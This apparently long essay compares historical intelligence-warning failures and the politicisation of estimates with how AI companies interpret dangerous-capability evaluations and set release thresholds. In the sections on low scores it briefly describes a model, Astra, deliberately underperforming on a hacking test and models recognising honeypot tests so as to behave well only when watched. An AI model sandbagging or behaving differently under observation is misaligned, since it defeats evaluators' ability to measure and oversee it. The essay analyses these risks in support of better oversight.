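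Most explanations of these events concern organisation or imagination. The Hoover Institution's *Strategic Surprise* (2026) points to legal and cultural barriers that kept foreign intelligence agencies and domestic law enforcement from sharing information in time. The political scientist Amy Zegart, whose book *Spying Blind* examines how the CIA and the FBI failed to adapt, called organisational deficiencies the root cause. The 9/11 Commission emphasised officials' failure to imagine how dangerous al-Qaeda was. The National WWII Museum notes that an official report on Pearl Harbor had made much the same complaint.

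Dahl thinks these diagnoses miss the main problem. According to Burkett's (2017) review of *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Dahl's view is that American leaders had strategic warning in 2001 but lacked intelligence precise enough to let them respond in time. The August brief fits this view well, because a president who believed every word of it would still have had to choose which airports, flights or buildings to protect.

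Dahl's view fits the lower-level information less well. Two names and a man in custody were precise enough for investigators to pursue, though nobody knows whether doing so would have uncovered the plot. A vague warning can also justify steps that take little effort. Bush could have asked every agency what it was doing about an attack at home, and the answers might have brought Moussaoui to the attention of people worried about hijackings. The commission found that domestic agencies had neither direction nor a plan for responding to the threat.

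AI evaluations also vary in how much a decision-maker can learn from them. A high score on a virology test is closer to the August brief, since it gives a company reason to worry without identifying who might misuse the model or how. If a model produces a working attack on a widely used browser, the company learns much more about what to fix and which features to restrict.

### 7 October 2023: a specific plan that officers did not believe

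On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian group that controlled Gaza, attacked southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Israel had already obtained a copy of the plan, so vague intelligence is a poor explanation for the failure. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that the roughly 40-page document described a rocket barrage, drones to knock out cameras and automated guns along the border, and gunmen then crossing in large numbers. Hamas followed it closely. The plan had no date, and Israeli officers judged it to be beyond the group's abilities.

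In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, warned that Hamas had held a day-long training exercise that closely resembled the plan. According to the newspaper, a colonel in the division responsible for Gaza praised her analysis but dismissed the scenario as imaginary. The analyst objected in writing, and the army did not strengthen the border in response.

In *Interview with Assoc. Prof. Erik J. Dahl* (2024), Dahl compares the officers' attitude with the conception of 1973. Israeli leaders appear to have believed that Hamas would not attempt a major, coordinated attack and could not carry one out. He also mentions that Hamas ran a successful deception campaign, and that female border surveillance soldiers gave last-minute warnings but their male superiors did not listen.

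In February 2025 the Israeli army published its own inquiries into the Hamas attack. They described a long-standing belief that Hamas was not interested in a full-scale war, and that intelligence would give warning if this changed. Officers noticed unusual signs the night before the attack, including the activation of dozens of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza. Senior commanders discussed the signs but did not conclude that an attack was imminent. In November 2025 a panel of former officers led by Sami Turgeman, a retired general, found several of the inquiries inadequate.

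The 2023 case is a useful test of Dahl's theory because one of its two conditions, precise warning, was largely met, while the other, receptive leaders, was not. The plan was far more precise than anything in Bush's brief, although it lacked a date, which was a serious gap. But calling a leader unreceptive explains little unless we know what would have made that leader listen.

In *Warning about War*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) treat a warning as an attempt at persuasion. They studied warnings about conflicts in Rwanda, Darfur, Georgia and Ukraine, and how three national governments and three international organisations received them. They challenge accounts that mainly blame leaders for being unreceptive or lacking political will. In their framework, persuasion also depends on the type of conflict, the political context, and the relationship between the person giving the warning and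 the person receiving it. One chapter distinguishes warnings from analysts and diplomats inside government from those of journalists and campaigning organisations outside it. The chapter also measures a warning's impact by more than whether the conflict was prevented, because a warning can change a leader's mind without leading to effective action.

Seen this way, the colonel in 2023 might have responded to a source he trusted more, or to a demonstration that the border defences could fail. He already had the plan and a report that Hamas was practising it, so he did not necessarily need more evidence of the same kind. Dahl similarly recommends that leaders and intelligence officers work together regularly, and that officers push back when a leader seems not to understand a warning's importance.

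Blaming failures on unclear warnings risks letting leaders off too lightly. Burkett, who works on the CIA's history staff, objects that when policymakers reject good intelligence, Dahl blames the agency for not having been clear or specific enough. Dahl anticipated this objection and replied that the harm is just as serious whether or not the analysts were right. That is a good reason to study the whole process, but it doesn't settle who should answer for a failure. The analyst in July 2023 gave a specific warning and repeated it after being rebuffed, so it would be strange to blame the failure mainly on how she wrote it.

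### When leaders believe a warning and still do little

Dahl's account of prevention has four steps: collection, analysis, dissemination, and a policymaker's willingness to accept the intelligence. But a policymaker can accept a warning and still not act on it. Alexander George and Jane Holl focused on this problem in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (1997), arguing that better warning will not necessarily produce a better response, because taking a warning seriously may force leaders to make decisions they would prefer to avoid. The prospect of a painful decision can also affect whether leaders believe the warning, and it gives them a motive to ask for another report.

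The intelligence was fairly clear before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. According to The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*, US agencies correctly identified the likely invasion, its timing and plausible ways it might unfold. The CIA director flew to Moscow to deliver a warning, and the government declassified intelligence unusually quickly. The article argues that the policy response still did not match the warning. That may be true, but the most forceful responses would have risked war with a nuclear power, so failing to stop the invasion does not prove that Western leaders ignored the intelligence. Reinhold makes a similar criticism of Dahl's book, arguing that even if President Lyndon Johnson had been more receptive to signs that the Soviet Union would invade Czechoslovakia in 1968, it is unclear what he could have done while the US was fighting in Vietnam.

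The table places each of the four main cases at the step where the most important loss occurred. These placements are debatable, particularly for Pearl Harbor. Someone who finds Wohlstetter more convincing than Dahl would place it at the interpretation step.

| Case | Main step | Why the warning failed |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | Producing the finding | Too vague: Americans had not decoded the most revealing naval messages, and Washington did not send Hawaii all that it had |
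| Yom Kippur War, 1973 | Interpreting it | Disbelieved until the last hours, when the most drastic response seemed too costly |
| 11 September 2001 | Passing it upward | Too vague at the top, while more specific evidence stayed in separate offices |
| 7 October 2023 | Believing it | Disbelieved, despite a detailed plan and a report of a rehearsal |

No single explanation covers all four attacks. Wohlstetter and Dahl are most helpful on 1941 and 2001, when leaders lacked a clear, specific picture. Betts is more helpful on 1973 and 2023, if his point about leaders also applies to intelligence chiefs and field commanders. George and Holl explain comparatively little, because in most of these attacks nobody in charge got as far as believing the warning and weighing the response; only Meir clearly did, on the morning of the 1973 attack.

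Their argument may matter more for AI companies. Executives there have a commercial reason to doubt a finding, but they also have more moderate options than Meir had. A company that has already built a restricted version of a product loses less by believing a bad finding than one that must choose between a full launch and none. Preparing the restricted version early could therefore make executives more willing to listen.

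### The objection from hindsight

All of these cases share a weakness as evidence. Historians chose them because the attacks happened, and knowing the outcome makes the earlier signs look clearer. Few people study memoranda that predicted wars that never happened. Meyer had a similar suspicion when he began his research, according to King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019). He kept encountering claims that leaders had ignored excellent warnings, and asked whether researchers overstate the quality of those warnings and underestimate how hard it is to know whom to believe. In a comment on Meyer and colleagues' book, Dahl agreed that warnings are rarely as clear or as numerous at the time as they later seem.

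Burkett's review also discusses *Constructing Cassandra*, a 2013 book by Milo Jones and Philippe Silberzahn about four CIA failures and the people who supposedly foresaw them. Burkett argues that none of the four cases includes a well-documented person who clearly predicted what would happen and whose views could have changed the outcome. For the Cuban missile crisis, the book's example is John McCone, then director of the CIA, who believed that the Soviet Union would take a risk in Cuba. McCone himself admitted that this judgement had little value until he had hard evidence. Burkett has an institutional reason to defend the agency, but his test for a genuine ignored warning, though demanding, is fair. Siman-Tov and the Unit 8200 analyst come much closer to passing it, because both put a specific warning in writing before the attack.

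Part of the difficulty comes from calling every warning a success or a failure. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) proposes a spectrum from full success to complete failure. Israel's mobilisation on the morning of 6 October 1973 would fall in between, since it came too late to prevent the surprise but still brought soldiers to the front sooner than they would have arrived without it.

Dahl (2011) addressed the problem of hindsight by studying attacks that did not succeed. For *The Plots that Failed*, he used press reports, government statements and court records to compile 176 failed plots against American targets between 1987 and October 2010. He counted a plot as failed if nobody carried it out, or if the attackers neither killed any intended victims nor caused significant destruction. His 2013 book lists 227 plots. He found that authorities usually disrupted plots by obtaining very precise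 information about particular groups, often through informants, undercover work or tips from the public. Analysts who pieced together subtle clues played a much smaller part than the debate after 2001 would suggest.

A plot to attack Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, is typical of what he describes. A shop clerk alerted the authorities after customers asked him to copy a video that showed them firing weapons and calling for jihad. The FBI eventually placed two informants in the group. Agents watched the men for 15 months and arrested them in May 2007 when they tried to buy machine guns.

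Dahl's best comparison is between two New York plots in 1993. In February, extremists bombed the World Trade Center. Later that year, the same intelligence and law enforcement agencies stopped a plan to bomb several other landmarks, including the United Nations headquarters and two road tunnels, and arrested the plotters while they were mixing explosives. Because of the earlier bombing, investigators were looking for similar groups and senior officials were more willing to listen. In his Belfer Center brief, Dahl argues that reorganisation cannot explain the different outcomes.

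The informant's history in that case suggests that receptivity mattered even more than Dahl's emphasis on collection implies. Emad Salem had infiltrated the same extremist circle before the World Trade Center bombing, but the FBI stopped using him in 1992 and brought him back after the attack. The bureau therefore had a promising source in both periods, and the main change was its greater interest in what he had to say.

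Dahl acknowledges a serious limitation in his data set, which contains only failed attacks and so cannot show whether tips and informants were equally common before successful ones. Salem, for example, was an informant before an attack that succeeded. The count of failures may also be too high, because terrorists discuss more operations than they could carry out, and some of the groups that authorities arrested might never have attacked anyone. Most of the Lackawanna Six, a group of Yemeni-Americans who had attended an al-Qaeda training camp, appear to have turned away from violence before their arrest. Still, a pair such as the two New York plots is better evidence than a disaster studied on its own. Anyone studying AI releases similarly needs to compare launches that a finding changed with launches that went ahead unchanged.

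Even a perfect comparison of successful and foiled attacks would omit warnings about attacks that nobody was planning. Dahl deliberately left out hoaxes and plots that proved unfounded. That makes sense for a study of how plots fail, but it means his data cannot show how often a precise tip from a trusted source was wrong. Elazar did not know this rate when he ordered the preparations of May 1973, and the Israelis who hesitated in October remembered only that responding to the last alarm had been expensive.

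## Why can the same test result look alarming to one reader and harmless to another?

AI developers do not know how often their tests for dangerous capabilities raise false alarms. To find out, they would need a large set of models already known to be dangerous or safe, and nobody has one. Two readers can therefore see the same score and disagree about how well the test works. Readers also differ in how likely they thought danger was beforehand and in what they would lose by delaying deployment, so better tests would reduce the disagreement but not end it.

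### Why a low score may not be reassuring

A model that breaks into a system during a test has shown that it can, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't, because someone with better tools or more patience might have got it to succeed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that more thorough testing cannot remove this limit. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that at first exploited only 5% of one common type of software flaw on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. After a project called Naptime improved its scaffolding, the tools and instructions that surround a model, the same model exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

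The problem is less severe for misuse than for a model acting on its own. To assess misuse, testers only have to bring out a model's abilities better than the likely attackers could. Barnett and Thiergart think this is feasible against amateurs but doubtful against governments. A model pursuing its own aims might use abilities that no human tester has discovered.

Such a model might also recognise a hacking test and deliberately do badly. Astra could do this convincingly when OpenAI told it to. If testers find deliberate underperformance, OpenAI's framework lets them either use an elicitation method that overcomes it or assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. The second option is sensible, but people will disagree about the bound because nobody has observed the ability it describes.

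Tests of a model's tendencies are also weaker when the model can recognise that it is being tested. In a "honeypot", testers give a model what looks like a chance to cause harm undetected. Bad behaviour is strong evidence of a problem, but good behaviour may only mean that the model recognised the test.

### Why a high score may not be alarming

Some tests become saturated, meaning most new models score near the top and their scores no longer distinguish a dangerous model from the rest. Others become contaminated when their questions or answers end up in a model's training data. The model may then have memorized the answers, in which case its score overstates its ability.

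Even a clean test usually measures a proxy for harm. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly will probably do about as well on more questions from the same set. But attackers do not choose their tasks from that set. Real attacks may be harder than the questions, or attackers may find an easier route that the testers never considered.

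These problems can occur together. If a virology test is contaminated and the testers also elicited the model's abilities poorly, the score could be too high or too low, and a reader cannot tell which.

### What companies left unexplained

In 2025 Zachary Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, published a critique of how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic report their evaluations. His main complaint was that the models often seemed to do well on the tests, but the companies concluded that they were safe enough without explaining why. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth, yet OpenAI judged that it was only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores for comparison. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet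 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which does not show that Sonnet 4 was harmless.

He also argued that poor elicitation made the models look weaker than they were. One of his examples, a Meta cybersecurity test that other researchers reran with better methods, appears to be the GPT-4 Turbo case. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. On part of a similar test, Anthropic reported 0.21 for a version of Claude that had already scored 0.51 when METR tested it, although Anthropic said the two scores were not directly comparable.

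Stein-Perlman called these examples cherry-picked, because companies published too little for anyone to analyse their elicitation systematically. He also accepted Meta's conclusion that its model was not dangerous, although Meta's test could not support that conclusion.

Reporting has since improved in at least one respect. Stein-Perlman wanted companies to say what results would change their minds, and OpenAI's system card for Astra gives warning thresholds for many of the scores. It is harder to check whether those thresholds are set at the right level.

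Anthropic has promised more explanation but less precision in advance. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires Risk Reports to estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that this goes further than a system card. However, Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Outsiders should therefore learn more about why the company went ahead, but often won't know beforehand what would have stopped it.

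### "Cannot rule out" and "serious possibility"

Many findings end in a phrase that readers can interpret very differently. "Cannot rule out" is true of both a 2% chance and a 90% chance, so a worried evaluator and a relaxed executive could both agree to it. OpenAI gave no probability when it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, or on 18 August, when it cited preliminary evidence that the model "may" meet the threshold. After more testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded on 1 September that Astra met the threshold.

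American intelligence analysts ran into the same problem in 1951. They wrote in an official estimate that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, what odds the phrase meant. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he personally put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planner was startled because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds.

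Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20-80 to 80-20. They had debated the text and sent it to the government without noticing that they disagreed about its main conclusion.

Kent and his colleague Max Foster drew up a chart that gave each of five expressions a range of probabilities. "Probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" meant about 93%, give or take six. They reserved "possible", without modifiers such as "serious", for important events whose likelihood nobody could estimate. Kent called his opponents "poets". They thought his numbers gave language a false precision. They also objected that many readers are poets too and will miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word, and Kent found this hard to answer.

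The US government eventually adopted something close to Kent's chart. According to the National Intelligence University, the attacks of 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons led Congress to require that reviewers check how well intelligence reports express uncertainty. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets seven bands:

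| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The standard also separates likelihood from confidence, which describes how good the evidence is, and forbids analysts from stating a level of both in the same sentence. AI evaluators could use the same distinction. A 30% chance of danger calls for more testing if the estimate comes from a rushed test, but may call for a decision if it follows months of work.

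Analysts do not always follow the standard. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief calls it restrictive and cumbersome, and argues that analysts often do their best work in a quick email or telephone call, where a seven-point scale is little use. The article also says analysts are "quite unlikely" to use the scale, and defines that phrase as less than 30% of the time. Neither the phrase nor the range appears in the standard, which gives some support to Kent's view.

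AI companies could easily adopt such a scale, and it would at least reveal disagreements like the one among Kent's colleagues, but it would not supply missing evidence. When evaluators cannot estimate the odds, "cannot rule out" is an honest verdict, as long as the executive knows that it does not mean "improbable".

### One warning, two conclusions

Even people who agree on how accurate a test is can draw different conclusions from it. Suppose a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. (The numbers in this example and the next are illustrative and do not describe any real evaluation.)

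One reader initially thinks a new model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Among 1,000 such models, 50 would be dangerous, and the test would flag 45 of them. It would also flag 190 of the 950 harmless ones. Only 45 of the 235 flagged models would be dangerous, so after seeing a flag this reader should raise their estimate to about 19%.

Another reader initially sees a 50% chance that the model is dangerous. Out of 1,000 such models, the test would flag 450 dangerous ones and 100 harmless ones, so if the test flags this model, the reader should raise that estimate to about 82%.

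| Belief before the test | After a flag | After no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 82% | 11% |

Both readers have treated the evidence correctly. A flag is 4.5 times as common among dangerous models as among harmless ones, so each reader multiplied their odds of danger by 4.5. They still disagree because they started with different estimates of those odds. Even after a reassuring result, the second reader would be more worried than the first was before the test.

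It would help if executives and evaluators wrote down their estimates of the risk before seeing the results. An executive who has released many models without a disaster might start near 5%, while a researcher who spends every day looking for routes to catastrophe might start near 50%. If they mainly disagree about those starting estimates, arguing about the test will do little to bring them together.

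More evidence would help too. If a second, independent test of the same accuracy also flagged the model, the first reader's estimate would rise from 19% to about 52%. This only works if the tests don't share a weakness, such as questions that leaked into the same training data, which could cause the same false alarm in both.

### How likely must danger be before a release should wait?

The decision to release a model depends on both the probability that it is dangerous and the cost of each choice. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would cause $100 billion of harm, and that a delay would cost $1 billion and prevent all of that harm. Society should then hold the model back if the chance of danger is above 1%, because 1% of $100 billion is $1 billion.

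If the developer would bear only 4% of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, it has $4 billion at stake. If it also pays the full cost of the delay, it gains by waiting only when the chance of danger is above 25%.

The first reader's estimate of 19% falls between the two thresholds. If that reader is the chief executive, releasing the model is worth the risk for the company but not for everyone else. Nobody has hidden or misunderstood the finding. A clearer report would change the decision only if it raised the executive's estimate above 25%.

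The developer's threshold would fall below 19% if it had to bear slightly more than 5% of the harm. A cheaper response would also lower the threshold. If extra safeguards cost $100 million and prevented the same harm, the developer would gain by adding them whenever the risk exceeded 2.5%.

Among other things, the example leaves out that executives may care about harm their company would never pay for, and that customers lose out when a useful model arrives late. If the customers' loss came to $4 billion, society's threshold would rise from 1% to 5%. But the two thresholds still differ as long as the developer bears most of the cost of waiting and little of the harm.

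A low threshold also means many false alarms. At exactly 1%, society would break even with 99 needless delays for each one that prevented a disaster. Few organisations would keep heeding warnings for that long. A single false alarm, which led to an expensive mobilisation in May 1973, made Israel's leaders more reluctant to mobilise again.

OpenAI does not publish a threshold of this kind. It requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, objected that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". One reader could take "sufficiently" to mean near 1% and another near 25%, and both could think they were following the policy.

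### Has precaution gone too far in biology?

If evaluators exaggerate a danger, the precautions use resources without any benefit. OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). There is some evidence that fears about models helping novices with biological weapons exceeded what models could do in 2025.

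*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and the people judging their samples did not know who had used AI.

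The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

Computer-based tests give a very different impression. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. Hong and colleagues suggest that such benchmarks may overstate how much AI helps novices in practice. Experts write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Laboratory work also requires manual skills that are hard to learn from text.

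But the trial is weaker evidence of safety than its headline result suggests. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds. Suppose someone thought beforehand that no effect and a doubling were equally likely. If the trial had the usual 5% chance of a false positive, its null result should lower that person's belief in a doubling only from 50% to about 40%.

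Other results in the trial leaned towards a modest benefit from AI. In a later analysis that combined all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

The models are now more than a year old, and 40% of the participants with access to them never uploaded an image for analysis. Participants also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry out the whole process. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

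The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks, but much weaker evidence about later models or people with more training. It makes the precautionary safeguards on Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, look more like a response to a false alarm, though adding them could still have been the right decision if they were a small burden compared with the harm that Anthropic could not rule out at the time.

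### When a rival has already released a similar model

The calculation changes if attackers can already use a similar model from another company. Suppose that holding back a second model would prevent only $10 billion of harm instead of $100 billion. The probability of danger above which a delay benefits society then rises from 1% to 10%. A developer that bears 4% of the harm would avoid at most $400 million in losses by waiting, while the delay would cost $1 billion, so it would not gain by waiting even if it were certain of the danger.

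Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) summarised the clause as a willingness to consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one. This summary fairly describes where the clause could lead, but it omits the conditions.

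Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce when this factor affects the group's recommendation.

Anthropic gave competition a more central place in its policy in February 2026. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic now argues that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, the least careful companies will set the pace and the developer that paused will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

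Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still includes an appendix on competitors. The appendix sets out when Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it lacks a strong enough case for safety. Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay until its own protections match theirs. Neither commitment applies if one careless competitor is close behind.

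If the argument that rivals already pose similar risks plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. This gives the Trust something close to a veto, which it does not have over ordinary decisions. Anthropic must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and acknowledge significant risks from its own models, even where it thinks it adds little to the total risk.

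There is a reasonable case for such clauses. A company that holds back a model when an equally dangerous one is freely available may give up a lot of money and influence without making anyone much safer. If a policy required this every time, the company might abandon it the first time the sacrifice was large.

The objection is that each developer can use earlier releases to justify its own. One company releases a model with weak safeguards, a second relaxes its safeguards on the grounds that the risk already exists, and a third cites both to do the same. Each step may add only a little risk, but the total keeps growing. Developers can also convince themselves that a rival is about to release something similar, which is hard for outsiders to check.

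OpenAI's conditions partly answer this objection. It must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, so it could not lower them to the level of the least careful competitor, but that competitor could still determine how far OpenAI lowers them. The requirement not to meaningfully increase overall risk is less protective, because OpenAI can apply it again after each release by a rival.

A fixed baseline would show how increases in risk add up. OpenAI already uses one to decide whether a model has High biological ability. It compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release cannot make the model count as less capable. When OpenAI rewrites the framework, it could also measure increases in overall risk from a fixed date.

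## How are findings bent before they reach the top?

Two people who read the same score differently can compare their reasons, but this is much harder if somebody has adjusted the finding before either of them sees it. Scholars of intelligence call such adjustment politicisation. *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (Rovner, 2008) defines it as the manipulation of intelligence to reflect policy preferences. Joshua Rovner, an American political scientist, developed this work into the book *Fixing the Facts* (2011), which covers Vietnam, the Soviet Union and Iraq. Under his definition, an executive who reads an alarming finding and releases the model anyway has ignored the finding but has not politicised it.

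### Pressure, signals and assumptions

A leader can bend findings most directly by demanding a particular conclusion or appointing people who will supply it. Rovner finds few clear examples of such demands, partly because leaders have good reason to hide them. Appointing a like-minded intelligence chief is safer for the leader and may work better, since the chief can replace uncooperative subordinates.

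Leaders can also signal what they want without asking for it. Paul O'Neill, a former US Treasury secretary, said that "you don't have to issue an edict, or twist arms, or be overt". A leader only has to make clear that he wants a justification for something he has already decided. Such signals are hard to tell from good management. In the 1980s Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director, edited analysts' drafts closely and sent many back. He said he was demanding more rigour, but some analysts suspected he would pass on only hawkish conclusions.

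A third form, and the one an organisation is least likely to notice in itself, comes from assumptions that nobody can safely question. Before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, some Japanese officials doubted that the United States would negotiate instead of fighting back, but they had little influence because victory was generally expected. Rovner counts this as politicisation, although it fits his definition badly because nobody has to manipulate anything.

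### Why bend a finding that you could ignore?

No law obliges a president to follow an intelligence estimate, but Rovner argues that domestic politics can still give a president reason to risk bending one. Before committing in public to a controversial policy, a leader can accept an unwelcome estimate or quietly disregard it. After the commitment, opponents who could do the leader real damage start to pay attention, and the leader wants to show that the experts agree. Intelligence agencies are especially useful for this because people assume they know secrets. If the agencies don't agree, the leader has a strong motive to press them until they do.

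Rovner tested this model on three pairs of cases involving governments, so it is a plausible but unproven account of companies. A chief executive who has announced a launch date has made a public commitment, and critics, regulators and investors may be watching. Executives who want to avoid the consequences of a bad finding probably have more reason than a president to influence the finding itself, because a safety framework leaves them less free to ignore it.

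In a 2014 interview, *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, Rovner concluded from his model that publishing intelligence makes it more useful in political arguments, which gives leaders more reason to interfere with it. He therefore favoured a return to secrecy. System cards create a similar incentive, because companies use the same document to inform the release decision and to defend it in public. But secrecy would also make outsiders much less likely to notice that a company had softened a finding.

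### Vietnam, 1967: who counts as an enemy?

In 1966 Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, compared American estimates of the strength of the Viet Cong, the communist-led forces fighting in South Vietnam, with captured Viet Cong documents. In Phu Yen province, the American estimate was 1,400 and the Viet Cong's own list had 11,000, according to Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of December 21*. That August Adams began circulating memos arguing that the national estimate was too low by as many as 200,000.

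Much of the argument was about definitions. In the LBJ Presidential Library's *Oral History Transcript* (1984), Adams described the question as "who south of the parallel do you count as enemies?" Full-time soldiers clearly counted, but the Viet Cong also had part-time village militias. The American military command in Saigon had kept its figure for irregular forces at 112,760 for more than a year and a half. By May 1967 the command put total enemy strength at 292,000, while the CIA thought it was probably around 500,000.

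The command had been telling the press that it was wearing the enemy down. On 20 August its deputy commander, General Creighton Abrams, cabled Washington that including the self-defence militias would raise the count of enemy forces to between 420,000 and 431,000. The figure given to reporters had been about 299,000. Abrams warned that journalists would draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion" and recommended leaving the militias out of the forthcoming national estimate. Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran the command's count, had privately told a CIA colleague that he too believed the higher figure but had to stay below 300,000.

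Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, wanted a number everyone could agree on. In September he sent his assistant George Carver to Saigon, where Carver found the military "stonewalling, obviously under orders". Four days after reporting this, Carver accepted most of the military's position. The agreed total of 249,000 left out political organisers, whom the agreement listed separately, and militias, for which it gave no number. Harold Ford, who wrote the CIA's history of the dispute, points out that Helms was also arguing with the military and the White House over whether bombing North Vietnam was working. Helms later said that it "didn't mean a damn" which figures the two sides agreed on.

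The final estimate, dated 13 November, was lower still, putting enemy military strength at no more than 208,000, compared with 285,000 to 305,000 the year before. The estimate did explain that the categories had changed, and it acknowledged that the enemy's total strength was "considerably greater", but this explanation was deep in the text, while the lower figure was in the conclusions. A week later General William Westmoreland, the American commander, told reporters in Washington that the enemy's strength was steadily declining.

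Carver always defended the compromise, and the CIA's head of analysis thought the evidence for the higher figure was too "spongy" to insist on. That would be a respectable argument if the military had believed its own number, but Hawkins and his former superior, General Joseph McChristian, later testified that the ceiling was artificial. Daniel Graham, the colonel who had defended it against Carver, eventually told a CIA analyst that "of course" he had not believed it.

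On 30 January 1968 communist forces launched the Tet Offensive, attacking 39 of South Vietnam's 44 provincial capitals within two days. The estimate had made the enemy look weaker, but an honest count might not have led CIA headquarters to expect the attack. The agency's Saigon station had warned in December of an all-out offensive, and headquarters analysts rejected the warning because they did not expect Hanoi to take such a risk. Carver told the White House that the station's assumptions seemed questionable.

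Vietnam fits Rovner's model well. He finds that President Lyndon Johnson's administration was content to ignore discouraging intelligence as late as 1966, but pressured the agencies after it began citing favourable intelligence in public.

### Team B, 1976: bending towards alarm

Nine years later Graham, by then a general, took part in another dispute, this time arguing that the CIA had underestimated an enemy. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists him as attending the panel's meeting that August.

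The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, believed that official estimates understated the threat from Soviet nuclear forces. In 1975 it proposed that outsiders analyse the same data. William Colby, then director of the CIA, deflected the idea, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, accepted it. The advisers helped choose the members of three panels, two of which examined technical questions. The name "Team B" usually refers to the third, which was led by Richard Pipes of Harvard. It examined Soviet objectives, and its members already had a pessimistic view of them.

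The panel concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. It predicted that Moscow would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was 235. The panel also had no evidence that the Soviets had deployed a system for finding submarines without using sound, but suggested that they might have deployed one anyway. Rovner objects that, on this reasoning, nothing the Soviets did could have changed the panel's mind.

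In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that outside review was legitimate and the technical panels had been useful, but that the choice of members for the panel on Soviet objectives had "predetermined" the outcome. The CIA made matters worse by sending fairly junior analysts to debate famous and articulate opponents. The committee also rejected a newspaper's claim that Team B had reversed the official estimate, so the panel's influence on that estimate is easy to exaggerate.

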